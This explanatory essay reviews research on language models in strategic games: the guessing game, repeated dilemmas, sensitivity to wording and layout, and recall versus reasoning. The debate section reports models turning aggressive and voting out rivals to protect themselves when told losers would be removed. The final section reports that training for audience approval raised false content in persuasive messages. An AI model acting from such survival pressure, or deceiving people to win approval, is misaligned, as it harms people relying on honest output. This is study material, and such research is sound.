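The guessing game shows how many steps ahead a player has thought more clearly than rock-paper-scissors, where any number of steps leads to one of the same three moves. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call it a beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes, in a 1936 passage quoted in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014), compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

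In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22. In general:

guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

The next guesses are about 15, 10 and 7, and they keep falling towards 0, the Nash equilibrium.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 16 versions of this game that people had already played. The prompt described the opponents, and each model answered 50 times per version. The table shows four versions with groups of 18. The winning number is calculated from the human average, since one extra guess barely changes the average of a group that size. In the first row, the target was half the average instead of two thirds.

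| Opponents | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 0.7 |

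The models nearly always guessed lower than people had, and Alekseenko and colleagues describe the models as more sophisticated. All four models in the table also guessed lower against the conference audience than against the economics students, which is the right response to opponents who reason further.

The models' guesses also depended on the prompt's wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, the average guess of a fifth model, GPT-4o mini, against students of various subjects rose from 22.2 to 33.5. By the formula, the model dropped from level 2 to level 1 although the game had not changed, so a level estimated from one prompt is a weak measure of how deeply a model can reason.

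The guessing game is also famous enough that models may have read about it, so a low guess could come from memory rather than reasoning. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) used a less familiar game, in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive that amount, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. Requesting 19 takes one step of reasoning, 18 takes two, and so on. According to Alekseenko and colleagues, the models reasoned less deeply than people in that game.

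### When deeper reasoning loses

A guess close to 0 is a sign of many steps of reasoning, but it usually loses against human players. Llama 4 Maverick guessed lowest in every row of the table and was furthest from the winning number in three of the four. In the second row, its average guess of 2.8 would have lost to any person who guessed between 3 and 43. Claude Sonnet 4, which guessed higher, came closest in three rows.

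The best guess is one step beyond what the others actually do. Against a group that averages 36.7, a level 2 guess is about right and a level 3 guess misses by almost ten. Extra steps of reasoning did not always help in the Colonel Blotto tournament either.

It is hard to say which models guessed badly, because Alekseenko and colleagues asked each model to play but also told it that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that thought it was being asked to act like a typical student should have guessed about 37 in the second row, while a model trying to win should have guessed about 24. Llama's guess was wrong for either purpose, but GPT-4o's guess of 22 was a good one for winning, though not for imitating a student.

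With only two players, 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does, because the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 10 and 40, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is much closer to 10. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of a conference audience chose 0.

The models also missed that the lower number always wins in the two-player game. In one answer, GPT-4o mini assumed that its opponent would pick about 50, took two thirds of that to get 33, then went one step further and chose 22. This would have been sensible in a large group. Llama's guesses averaged 0.9 against a conference audience but 18.7 against first-year students. A player who understood the two-player game would have chosen 0 against both, so even Llama's very low guesses are not good evidence that it did.

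All five models date from 2024 or 2025. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the guessing game in its tests of 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's score is how often it wins against the recorded guesses of real people. This is a better measure than distance from 0, because a model can score well only by reasoning one step further than its human rivals. Across the tests of how well models predict people, general-purpose models predicted the average response fairly accurately but underestimated how much people vary. That weakness should matter little in a large guessing game, where the target depends only on the average.

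### How people change their play against models

To predict people, a model also has to account for what they expect from models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds game once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. A win was worth £3. The students guessed 29 on average against each other and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points.

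Much of the difference came from students who switched to 0. Students with high strategic ability, who had solved the two-player game and passed two other checks, were especially likely to switch. Those who chose 0 often said they expected the models to reason well. Some also expected the models to cooperate. This is surprising in a game with one prize, although players who all choose 0 share it equally.

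Barak and Costa-Gomes used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which did neither. Both models picked 50. The students had greatly overestimated them, but this did not hurt the students' chances of winning, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. A guess of 0, for example, sets the target at 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. This holds only because the group is small. A guess of 0 would lose against four or more rivals who all picked 50.

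*How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025) found a similar reaction when people played the guessing game against people advised by an AI system. The players facing them overestimated what the AI could do and reasoned more steps ahead. But in the Blotto tournaments, people hardly changed their allocations when models joined. One possible reason is that the guessing game has an obvious response to a clever opponent, which is to reason further and guess lower, while Blotto has no equally simple adjustment.

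This reaction complicates comparisons that use old human data. A model that correctly expects people to average 37 when they play each other may guess too high against people who choose lower numbers because they know they are facing a model. The guesses recorded in *BehaviorBench* also come from people playing each other, so they have the same limitation.

### Forgiveness and taking turns

In a one-round guessing game, a player has to predict a stranger. Players who meet repeatedly can learn from each other's past moves and also influence later ones. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied this with GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of that generation. The models played 144 kinds of two-player, two-choice games for ten rounds each. GPT-4 did best overall. It did particularly well in games where pursuing its own interest was enough and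 less well in games where the players had to coordinate.

One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 8 points, and if both defect, each gets 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after its opponent defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the opponent cooperated in every later round.

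Holding a grudge earned more points against that opponent, a simple program that would never retaliate. A player who defects from the second round on earns 90 points over the ten rounds, compared with 72 for cooperating throughout. Against a person who answers defection with defection, the same behaviour would leave both players with 5 points a round instead of the 8 they would get from cooperating. GPT-4 started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving.

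Not all models at the time were this harsh. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models generally cooperated more than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4 was also unusual in that it did not change its play in the last round or when the chance of another round varied, whereas people often cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Later models seem to respond more to how long the game will last. Zheng and colleagues found that models cooperated more when future rounds were possible, and the Gemini agents in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game stopped limiting their output as the last round approached.

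GPT-4's main failure was in a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, neither gets anything. People often alternate between the two events, which earns each player an average of 8.5 points a round.

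Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two chose the same event only half the time. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and the program 3.5. Changing the wording, labels and payoffs did not help.

GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves well enough, but it did not use those predictions when choosing its own. When Akata and colleagues asked it what its partner would do next, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it was only watching the game. Once the prompt told GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns from the fifth round.

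The same change helped when GPT-4 played with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play ten rounds of each game against one of the two versions, without telling them whether their partner was a person. With the version that predicted first, participants coordinated more often and earned more in the Battle of the Sexes. Mutual cooperation also rose slightly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but participants' scores there did not clearly improve. Participants were also more likely to think this version was human.

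In the games between models and programs, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so it had no room to work out its partner's next move before choosing its own. Reasoning models can predict that move without being asked, so GPT-4's failure to take turns is weak evidence of how they would play.

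## How instructions, feedback and the choice of model change competitiveness

GPT-4 learned to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes only after a change to its instructions. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, one of the two prompts led to much higher prices than the other. It is hard to say how competitive a model is when its behavior depends partly on the experimenter's instructions.

Experimenters choose what goal to give an agent. In the Vending-Bench Arena, for example, an agent told only to finish first has less reason to keep a price agreement than one told to build a large balance. Experimenters also choose what to call the situation, what feedback the agent gets and from whom, and which model to use. Many experiments change several of these at once.

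### Debates in which only one agent survives

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) changed the agents' goal but kept the task the same. Several models debate over multiple rounds, and each sees all earlier proposals. In the standard version, they just work on the task. In the competitive version, their instructions add that the debate is a zero-sum game with one winner, that an agent wins only if an evaluator adopts its proposal, and that the losers "will be removed from the platform". Completing the task is still the first priority.

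The smaller group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and the group of ten added six more models. The models answered factual questions that require a lot of searching, drafted research proposals and wrote short argumentative essays. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for boasting, inflammatory tone, aggression and flattery, and the average of these four ratings is the over-competition score. The table shows the results for four debaters. Its last column gives the share of correct answers for the factual questions and an average fact-checking score, from 0 to 1, for the other tasks.

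| Task | Version | Boasting | Inflammatory tone | Aggression | Flattery | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Standard | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Essay | One survivor | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Essay | One survivor, fair judge | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Proposal | Standard | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Proposal | One survivor | 2.62 | 0.28 | 1.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
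| Proposal | One survivor, fair judge | 1.76 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Factual question | Standard | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Factual question | One survivor | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Factual question | One survivor, fair judge | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Aggression and inflammatory language were almost absent from the standard debates, though the agents already boasted somewhat in essays and proposals. Aggression increased with the survival prompt, and one debater called its rivals' privacy plans "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". Some of the increase may be ordinary criticism, because the rating instructions define aggression to include presenting a rival's idea as incomplete or inferior.

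The survival prompt combines a single winner, an evaluator to persuade and a threat of removal, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. An agent that needs an evaluator's approval has a reason to advertise its proposal even if losing has no penalty. Removing only the threat would show how much of the effect came from the agents' supposed wish to survive.

Correctness fell sharply in essays and proposals but only from 24 to 20 percent on factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents have more room to compete by other means when there is no right answer to converge on.

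With ten debaters, the over-competition score was 0.92 for essays and 0.89 for proposals, compared with 1.18 and 1.15 with four. The six added models may have been less competitive, so the drop doesn't show that larger groups compete less. The paper reports a standard debate only for the group of four, so we can't tell how much the survival prompt changed the group of ten.

### What a judge changes

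The fair judge in the table is another model that scores the proposals after each round and gives advice. It reduced the over-competition score on every task and for both group sizes. It also made essays and proposals more accurate, but lowered the share of correct answers to factual questions from 20 to 10 percent with four debaters and from 23 to 10 percent with ten.

Ma and colleagues think the judge discouraged the guesses that hard search questions require. The judge may instead have steered the group towards a confident wrong answer, because its instructions don't include the right answer and one of its four criteria is how much confidence an answer shows.

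When a biased judge always praised one agent by name, the agents used much more flattery, especially Gemini, Grok and Claude. They were still less aggressive and inflammatory than with no judge. Flattery is a sensible way to compete when the judge evaluates proposals by who wrote them rather than by what they say.

In a further version, the agents voted to eliminate the one with the worst proposal. The ratings averaged 0.70 for essays and 0.59 for proposals, about the same as with a fair judge. But Claude Opus 4, the most inflammatory of the four under pressure, was usually eliminated first, and its absence may have made the later rounds calmer. The agents also competed partly through their votes. Over three rounds of essay debates, the ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.80 for stated desire to win and from 0.08 to 0.42 for voting against others to protect oneself.

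### Whether stronger models compete harder

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive of the ten models and ChatGPT-4o the least. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability does not indicate how much it over-competes. GPT-5, for example, was fairly restrained although it came second to Gemini on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. But they also report a weak tendency in the same paper for higher-ranked models to compete harder.

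The data cannot show whether a model's ability is related to its competitiveness, because all ten models came from the top of the ranking and differed little in ability. With only ten models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 15 models, from a Llama model with three billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.5, and found no clear relationship between ability and how often models chose the outcome that was best for everyone.

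Ma and colleagues also asked the debaters to reflect on each debate, once as its supposed winner and once as a loser, and ranked the models by kindness from their answers. In the group of four, every model accepted its punishment as a loser at least 98 percent of the time. In the group of ten, the same four models accepted it at most 8 percent of the time and otherwise named someone they said deserved it more. A reversal this complete probably comes from a change in the questionnaire or in how the answers were classified, so the kindness ranking is weak evidence about the models' character.

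### The same payoffs in a different story

The debate prompt changed what an agent had to do to win. Other studies keep the payoffs the same and change only the description of the game. An early example, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), tested three models on four games, each presented with five different stories, such as a meeting between two chief executives or two friends trying to reach a compromise. It ran each combination of model, game and story 300 times.

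In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read approximate cooperation rates off the published charts. Two of the games are enough to show the pattern. The Prisoner's Delight reverses the incentive of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each player earns more by cooperating.

| Game and story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, chief executives | 8.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
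| Dilemma, friends | 32.3% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Delight, chief executives | 19.0% | 100% | 86.0% |
| Delight, friends | 43.3% | 100% | 100% |

When GPT-4 played a chief executive, it chose the option that earned it the most in both games, so it could evidently understand the payoffs. When it played a friend, it cooperated in both. GPT-3.5's choices changed less in the Dilemma, but Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that this stability does not show skill. GPT-3.5 mostly defected even in the Delight, where defecting only lowered its score.

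The friends story was also an extreme case. Across the other four, which included a summit between heads of state, GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs. When it played a friend, it wrote about preserving the relationship, even though the game had only one round. A model that assumes friendship is worth something beyond the points isn't playing only for the listed payoffs.

Newer models also respond to the story around a game. Cobben and colleagues wrote 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas about serious risks, such as one in which a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected, which is the Nash equilibrium, about 91 percent of the time. In a separate test, they added numerical payoffs to the stories. This reduced the share of results that were best for both players by 10.6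 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. Some GPT-5 models changed a great deal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed.

Framing can also affect an agent during a longer task. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a counterparty repeatedly asked a simulated trading agent to make trades that could hurt clients. Framing in terms of losses made the agent 15 percentage points more likely to trade in the requested direction, though such a trade does not prove that the agent meant to collude.

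### Labels and bullet points

Changing the labels on the choices in a game can affect how models play as much as adding a whole story. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated at or near 100 percent of the time when the choices were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs changed. When the choices were called "Circle" and "Square", the models mixed the two.

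Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the descriptions of both the player and the game in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. One version of the instructions used moral language, replacing "Defect" with "Exploit the other person for personal gain" (wording from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, 2026). This version generally led to more cooperation.

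The layout of the prompt had an even larger effect. Ye and colleagues described the same strategic, payoff-maximising player in plain prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with that opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have defected almost every round with the table and almost never with the prose.

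The gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a detail that is harmless in one model will be harmless in another. Changing how the prompt displayed the history of earlier rounds had little effect.

### The Wall Street Game

People also respond to a game's name. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) ran a Prisoner's Dilemma of several rounds with American students and with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Some were told it was the Community Game and others that it was the Wall Street Game. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people were far less likely to cooperate in the Wall Street Game, and most ended with fewer points. The name affected players' choices much more than people asked to predict those choices had expected,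 and players' reputations did not predict who cooperated.

People are sensitive to framing too, so this sensitivity doesn't show that a player has no disposition. A game's name can also be useful information. Someone who cooperates only with cooperative partners can reasonably take "Community Game" as a hint that their partner will cooperate. GPT-4's response to the friends story may be similar, though a switch between 0 and 98.7 percent would be unusual in a group of people.

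Bullet points contain no such hint. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that models respond to surface wording in ways that people do not. The 76-point change caused by layout looks like an example, although Ye and colleagues did not test the three layouts on people. The result is strong evidence against calling GPT-5.2 cooperative or competitive on the basis of one prompt, but weaker evidence against narrower claims, such as that one model cooperates more than another across many wordings.

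### Differences that remain when the prompt is the same

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on the same 38 games. The choices were labelled with randomly assigned letters, so a preference for the word "cooperate" cannot explain the results. In auctions and Colonel Blotto, all the models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. In cooperation games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

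Part of that gap may come from the models facing different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models, and an agent that returns cooperation will look better among cooperative partners. But the two models also responded differently to the same move. After an opponent cooperated, Claude cooperated 92.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 percent. Both rarely cooperated after an opponent defected.

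Affonso did not test different stories at scale, so these rates are worth comparing with the results from Cobben and colleagues' one-round dilemmas, in which each model played against itself.

| Model | Affonso, cooperation rate | Cobben and colleagues, mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks far more cooperative than the two small GPT-5 models in one study and far less cooperative in the other. The number of rounds could explain Gemini's result, because in Affonso's ten-round games it cooperated until the last round and then always defected, and the only round of a one-round game is also the last. The number of rounds cannot explain why the GPT-5 models became more cooperative, so the stories probably had some effect. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated at high rates in both studies, about 70 and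 98 percent, and the two results together are better evidence of a stable tendency than either alone.

### Why 300 copies are not 300 competitors

Running one model 300 times is closer to questioning one person 300 times than to questioning 300 people, and Lee's 20 repetitions of each market have the same limitation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating such runs as separate participants makes the results look more precise than they are.

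Suppose a researcher wants to know the average cooperation rate across models. With m models and n runs of each, the typical error is

√(B² / m + W² / (m × n))

where B is the spread between models and W the spread between runs of one model. If B is 25 percentage points, roughly the spread among the rates Affonso reports, and W is 45, then 300 runs of one model leave a typical error of about 25 points. Ten times as many runs barely reduce it. Ten models with 30 runs each reduce it to about 8 points at the same number of runs. The real improvement would be smaller if several of the models came from one company, since related models often behave alike.

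Averages can also hide differences between individual players. If half of a group of people cooperate, some may be steady cooperators and others steady defectors, whereas if copies of one model cooperate half the time, each copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In a market with both kinds of people, a competitor can exploit the cooperators and has reason to fear the defectors, but a market of copies may contain neither kind.

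Copies of one model still suit some questions, such as how shops in a town would compete if they all bought the same model. A simulation with copies is closer to that town than one with ten different models. The similarity of a model's answers is also easy to overstate. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a language, so some similarity is unavoidable. It is more useful to compare how much a model's answers vary with how much people's answers to the same prompt vary.

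### Better experiments

Adding agents to each simulation is probably not the best use of a budget. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether simulations reproduced known effects from studies of people, and found that the outcome depended on the model and the wording but not significantly on the number of agents. Ye and colleagues recommend testing models from several developers and trying a range of wordings instead of just two. An experimenter can also randomise the names of the choices, as Affonso did, or multiply all the payoffs by the same number and play the game in another language, as in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025).

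Giving agents different personas is a less certain remedy. *Representation Without Control* cites evidence that a model's answers remain too similar across personas, and in Ye and colleagues' experiment, changing only the layout of a persona made a difference. Researchers who use personas should therefore vary the layout separately from the content and check that the agents differ about as much as people do.

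Ye and colleagues consider the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to such choices, and reply that other fields have developed standard checks for them. They accept that testing every detail would cost too much, and suggest testing most thoroughly the details that could explain the claimed result. Some of this testing needs no extra money. Lorè and Heydari's design required 18,000 runs, 300 for each of 60 combinations of model, game and story. They could have split each set of 300 into 30 runs for each of ten wordings of the story, and 30 runs would still have been plenty to detect GPT-4's switch from 0 to 98.7 percent.

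## Remembered solutions, trained habits or reasoning about the rival

GPT-5.2 cooperated when its instructions were in prose and defected when the same instructions, with the same payoffs, were in a table. An agent that always worked out its best move from the payoffs would have played the same way both times. The layout may have led the model to recall different material from its training text, or triggered a habit learned in later training. The model may also have been trying to work out a good reply to its rival, but unreliably.

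### What each explanation predicts

A developer first trains a language model to continue text, including game theory textbooks and stories about price wars. The developer then trains it by rewarding some responses over others. Remembered solutions come from the text, while a habit such as agreeableness usually comes from the rewards. Reasoning about the rival means working out a move from the rules and the rival's past moves, whichever stage of training made that possible.

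These explanations predict different results when an experimenter makes a familiar game unfamiliar:

| Change | Recall | Trained habit | Reasoning about the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the game, keep the payoffs | Play gets worse if the model no longer recognises the game | Play changes only if the new words set off a different habit | Play stays the same |
| Keep the name, change the best move | The model repeats the old answer | The model keeps its usual style | The model switches to the new best move |
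| Invent a new game | The model borrows an answer from a similar game | The model keeps its usual style | The model plays well if the calculation isn't too hard |
| Keep the game, change the rival | Play changes only if the text covers that kind of rival | Play changes little | The reply changes with the rival |

More than one explanation can be true of the same decision. An agent in a Cournot duopoly might remember the textbook quantity, prefer to produce a little less because training made it agreeable, and check whether its rival has also been producing less. Training can also teach a method of calculation, which is then both a habit and a way of reasoning.

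The claim that a model "genuinely" reasons about its rival can mean that it replies well to many rivals under many rules, including ones it has never met, or that it forms some representation of the rival and uses it to choose. The first is a claim about behaviour and the second about internal process. A table listing the right reply to every situation would pass any test of behaviour without forming such a representation. The programs that predicted moves in rock-paper-scissors are also evidence only about behaviour.

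A shop owner who wants to predict an agent's prices next month mostly needs to know how the agent behaves. How it reaches its decisions matters more in untested situations, because a model that only recalls answers could fail there without warning.

### Textbook answers

Zhao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had memorised the business theories that its restaurants seemed to confirm, and they ask whether agents can go beyond such texts. Their restaurant town doesn't test this, because the textbook advice also worked there. A better test would be a town where the advice fails, for example because customers avoid any restaurant that changes its menu. An agent that only recalled the advice would keep adding dishes and lose customers, while one that learned from its records would stop.

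Teo, an independent researcher, makes recall the centre of a general theory. It can be written as two equations:

human choice = standard solution + δ

model choice = standard solution

The standard solution is what a player with unlimited ability to calculate would do, and δ is the human deviation from it. In the guessing game, the standard solution is 0, so a group of people who average 36.7 have a δ of 36.7. Teo argues that people deviate because their ability to calculate is limited, while a model avoids this limit by retrieving the solution from its training text. In a game that the text doesn't cover, the model has to calculate too, and Teo expects it to make errors that depend on its training text and computing budget rather than on human limits such as working memory.

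Some results fit this theory. Models usually guess lower than people in the guessing game, and GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in the standard auctions with private values. But Teo's own review includes results that contradict the second equation. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the standard solution is never to cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. GPT-3.5 also gave more than people did when it divided money with a player who had no say, although the standard solution is to keep everything.

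Models newer than GPT-3.5 have also missed textbook solutions. GPT-4o bid too little in second-price auctions, and models from 2024 and 2025 often missed the best choice in the two-player guessing game. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey from early 2025, reports that models had trouble finding the best actions in classic games. If models reliably retrieved solutions from their training text, these should have been among the easiest games for them. Teo could reply that training text also contains stories about fairness and records of what people did in experiments, which models may retrieve instead of the solution. That is plausible, but if so, the theory no longer predicts that δ is close to zero for models.

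Teo proposes four tests to tell human deviations from those of models:

- People's δ should depend on features of the game, such as the stakes, the framing and whether the opponent is identifiable.
- It should be skewed in the direction that a known bias, such as loss aversion, predicts.
- In repeated games, a person's last choice should help predict the next one even after allowing for the state of the game, while a model's should not.
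- People's δ should stay about the same across at least five paraphrases of the instructions, while a model that imitates human behaviour should be sensitive to them.

Synonyms alone considerably changed GPT-4o mini's guesses in the guessing game, which gives the paraphrase test some support for models. However, nobody gave those two wordings to people. The test also conflicts with the first one unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as a paraphrase. For example, calling a Prisoner's Dilemma the Wall Street Game changed people's choices a great deal, even though it left the rules the same, as a paraphrase does.

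The test of repeated play has a similar problem. GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent had defected once, so its choices depended on the past. But the analysis might not show this dependence if it counts the record of past moves as part of the game's state.

### Disguised and invented games

One way to test recall is to disguise a game that every model knows. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe. One of its disguises uses a magic square, in which the numbers from 1 to 9 fill a grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

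2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8

Two people can play tic-tac-toe without a board by taking turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins.

Each model played 100 games under each set of rules. Models often recognised tic-tac-toe in the milder disguises. In a harder version of the magic square, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognised the game in only a quarter of its reasoning traces, yet it played almost perfectly. When a story hid the game, the model recognised it even less often, but its play got only a little worse.

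This is good evidence that the model was not just recalling familiar positions. It would be stronger if the researchers had measured recognition in some other way, because a model can use what it knows about tic-tac-toe without writing the name. The result is also little evidence about larger games, because tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a model can work through the likely continuations in its reasoning.

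Chess has far too many positions for a model to memorize them all. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (January 2026) found that models played decently in positions like those they had probably seen in training. In unfamiliar positions, models without extended reasoning made many more illegal moves and did no better than choosing moves at random. Reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The study predates the strongest current models, so its findings on reasoning may already be outdated.

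Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, avoided familiar games altogether. They generated random tables of payoffs for two-player zero-sum games and asked a model how often each player should choose each action. In this small example, the numbers are what the row player wins from the column player:

| | Left | Right |
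|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top a third of the time and the column player chooses Left a third of the time. Nie and colleagues measure how far an answer is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. If both players choose each action half the time, each could gain 0.5, for a total of 1. They divide this total by twice the range of payoffs, which makes the divisor 8 in this game and the result 0.125. An answer succeeds only if the result is below 0.10, so this one fails. Choosing Top and Left 40 percent of the time would pass, with a result of 0.05.

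Nie and colleagues mainly used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It answered correctly on textbook games but did poorly on the random ones. They then trained it on games with two or three actions per player. Some versions learned from solved examples, and others received only a score for how close each answer was to equilibrium.

| Success rate (%) | 2 actions | 3 actions | 5 actions | 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
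| Untrained model | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Every action equally likely | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on solved examples | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Trained on scores | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

The untrained model did far worse than a simple rule that picks the action with the least bad outcome. Showing it three solved examples in the prompt cut its success in the smallest games from 34 to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was matching templates rather than calculating.

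The contrast with textbook games probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the task here was also harder. In a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model only has to name an action, but here it had to give exact probabilities for both players in a strict format. The format alone can cause failures, and a larger Qwen model gave a usable answer only 8 percent of the time. Testing a famous zero-sum game in the same format, with and without its name, would separate the effect of recognizing the game from the difficulty of the task.

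The training results are more informative because the trained models succeeded in games larger than any they had practised on. The table counts the best of four answers, which raises the success rates. On the first answer alone, the model trained on solved examples succeeded in 33 percent of games with five actions, while the untrained model succeeded in none.

Nie and colleagues also hid a three-action game inside one with 12 actions per player by adding actions that no sensible player would use. The version trained on solved examples still succeeded about 95 percent of the time, so it had evidently learned to discard bad actions and not just to remember answers. When the extra payoffs were random, so that the added actions mattered and the game was truly large, it succeeded only 6 percent of the time.

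Training on scores had one theoretical advantage. A small change in the payoffs can make a solver's answer jump from one strategy to another, but it changes the exploitability of a given answer by at most twice the largest change in any payoff. This stability might help a model handle new kinds of payoffs, but the results varied too much between training runs to show an average advantage.

### Habits learned from an audience

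Markets reward sellers for winning customers, not for finding an equilibrium. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what a model learns from that reward. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in three simulated contests, in which the models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories.

In the sales contest, the model wrote two pitches for the same product. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, who each commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. To look for deception, they had GPT-4o compare each message with the original product description,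 biography or article.

The table shows the results of the second version, on products, politicians and articles that had not appeared in training.

| Contest and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
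| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

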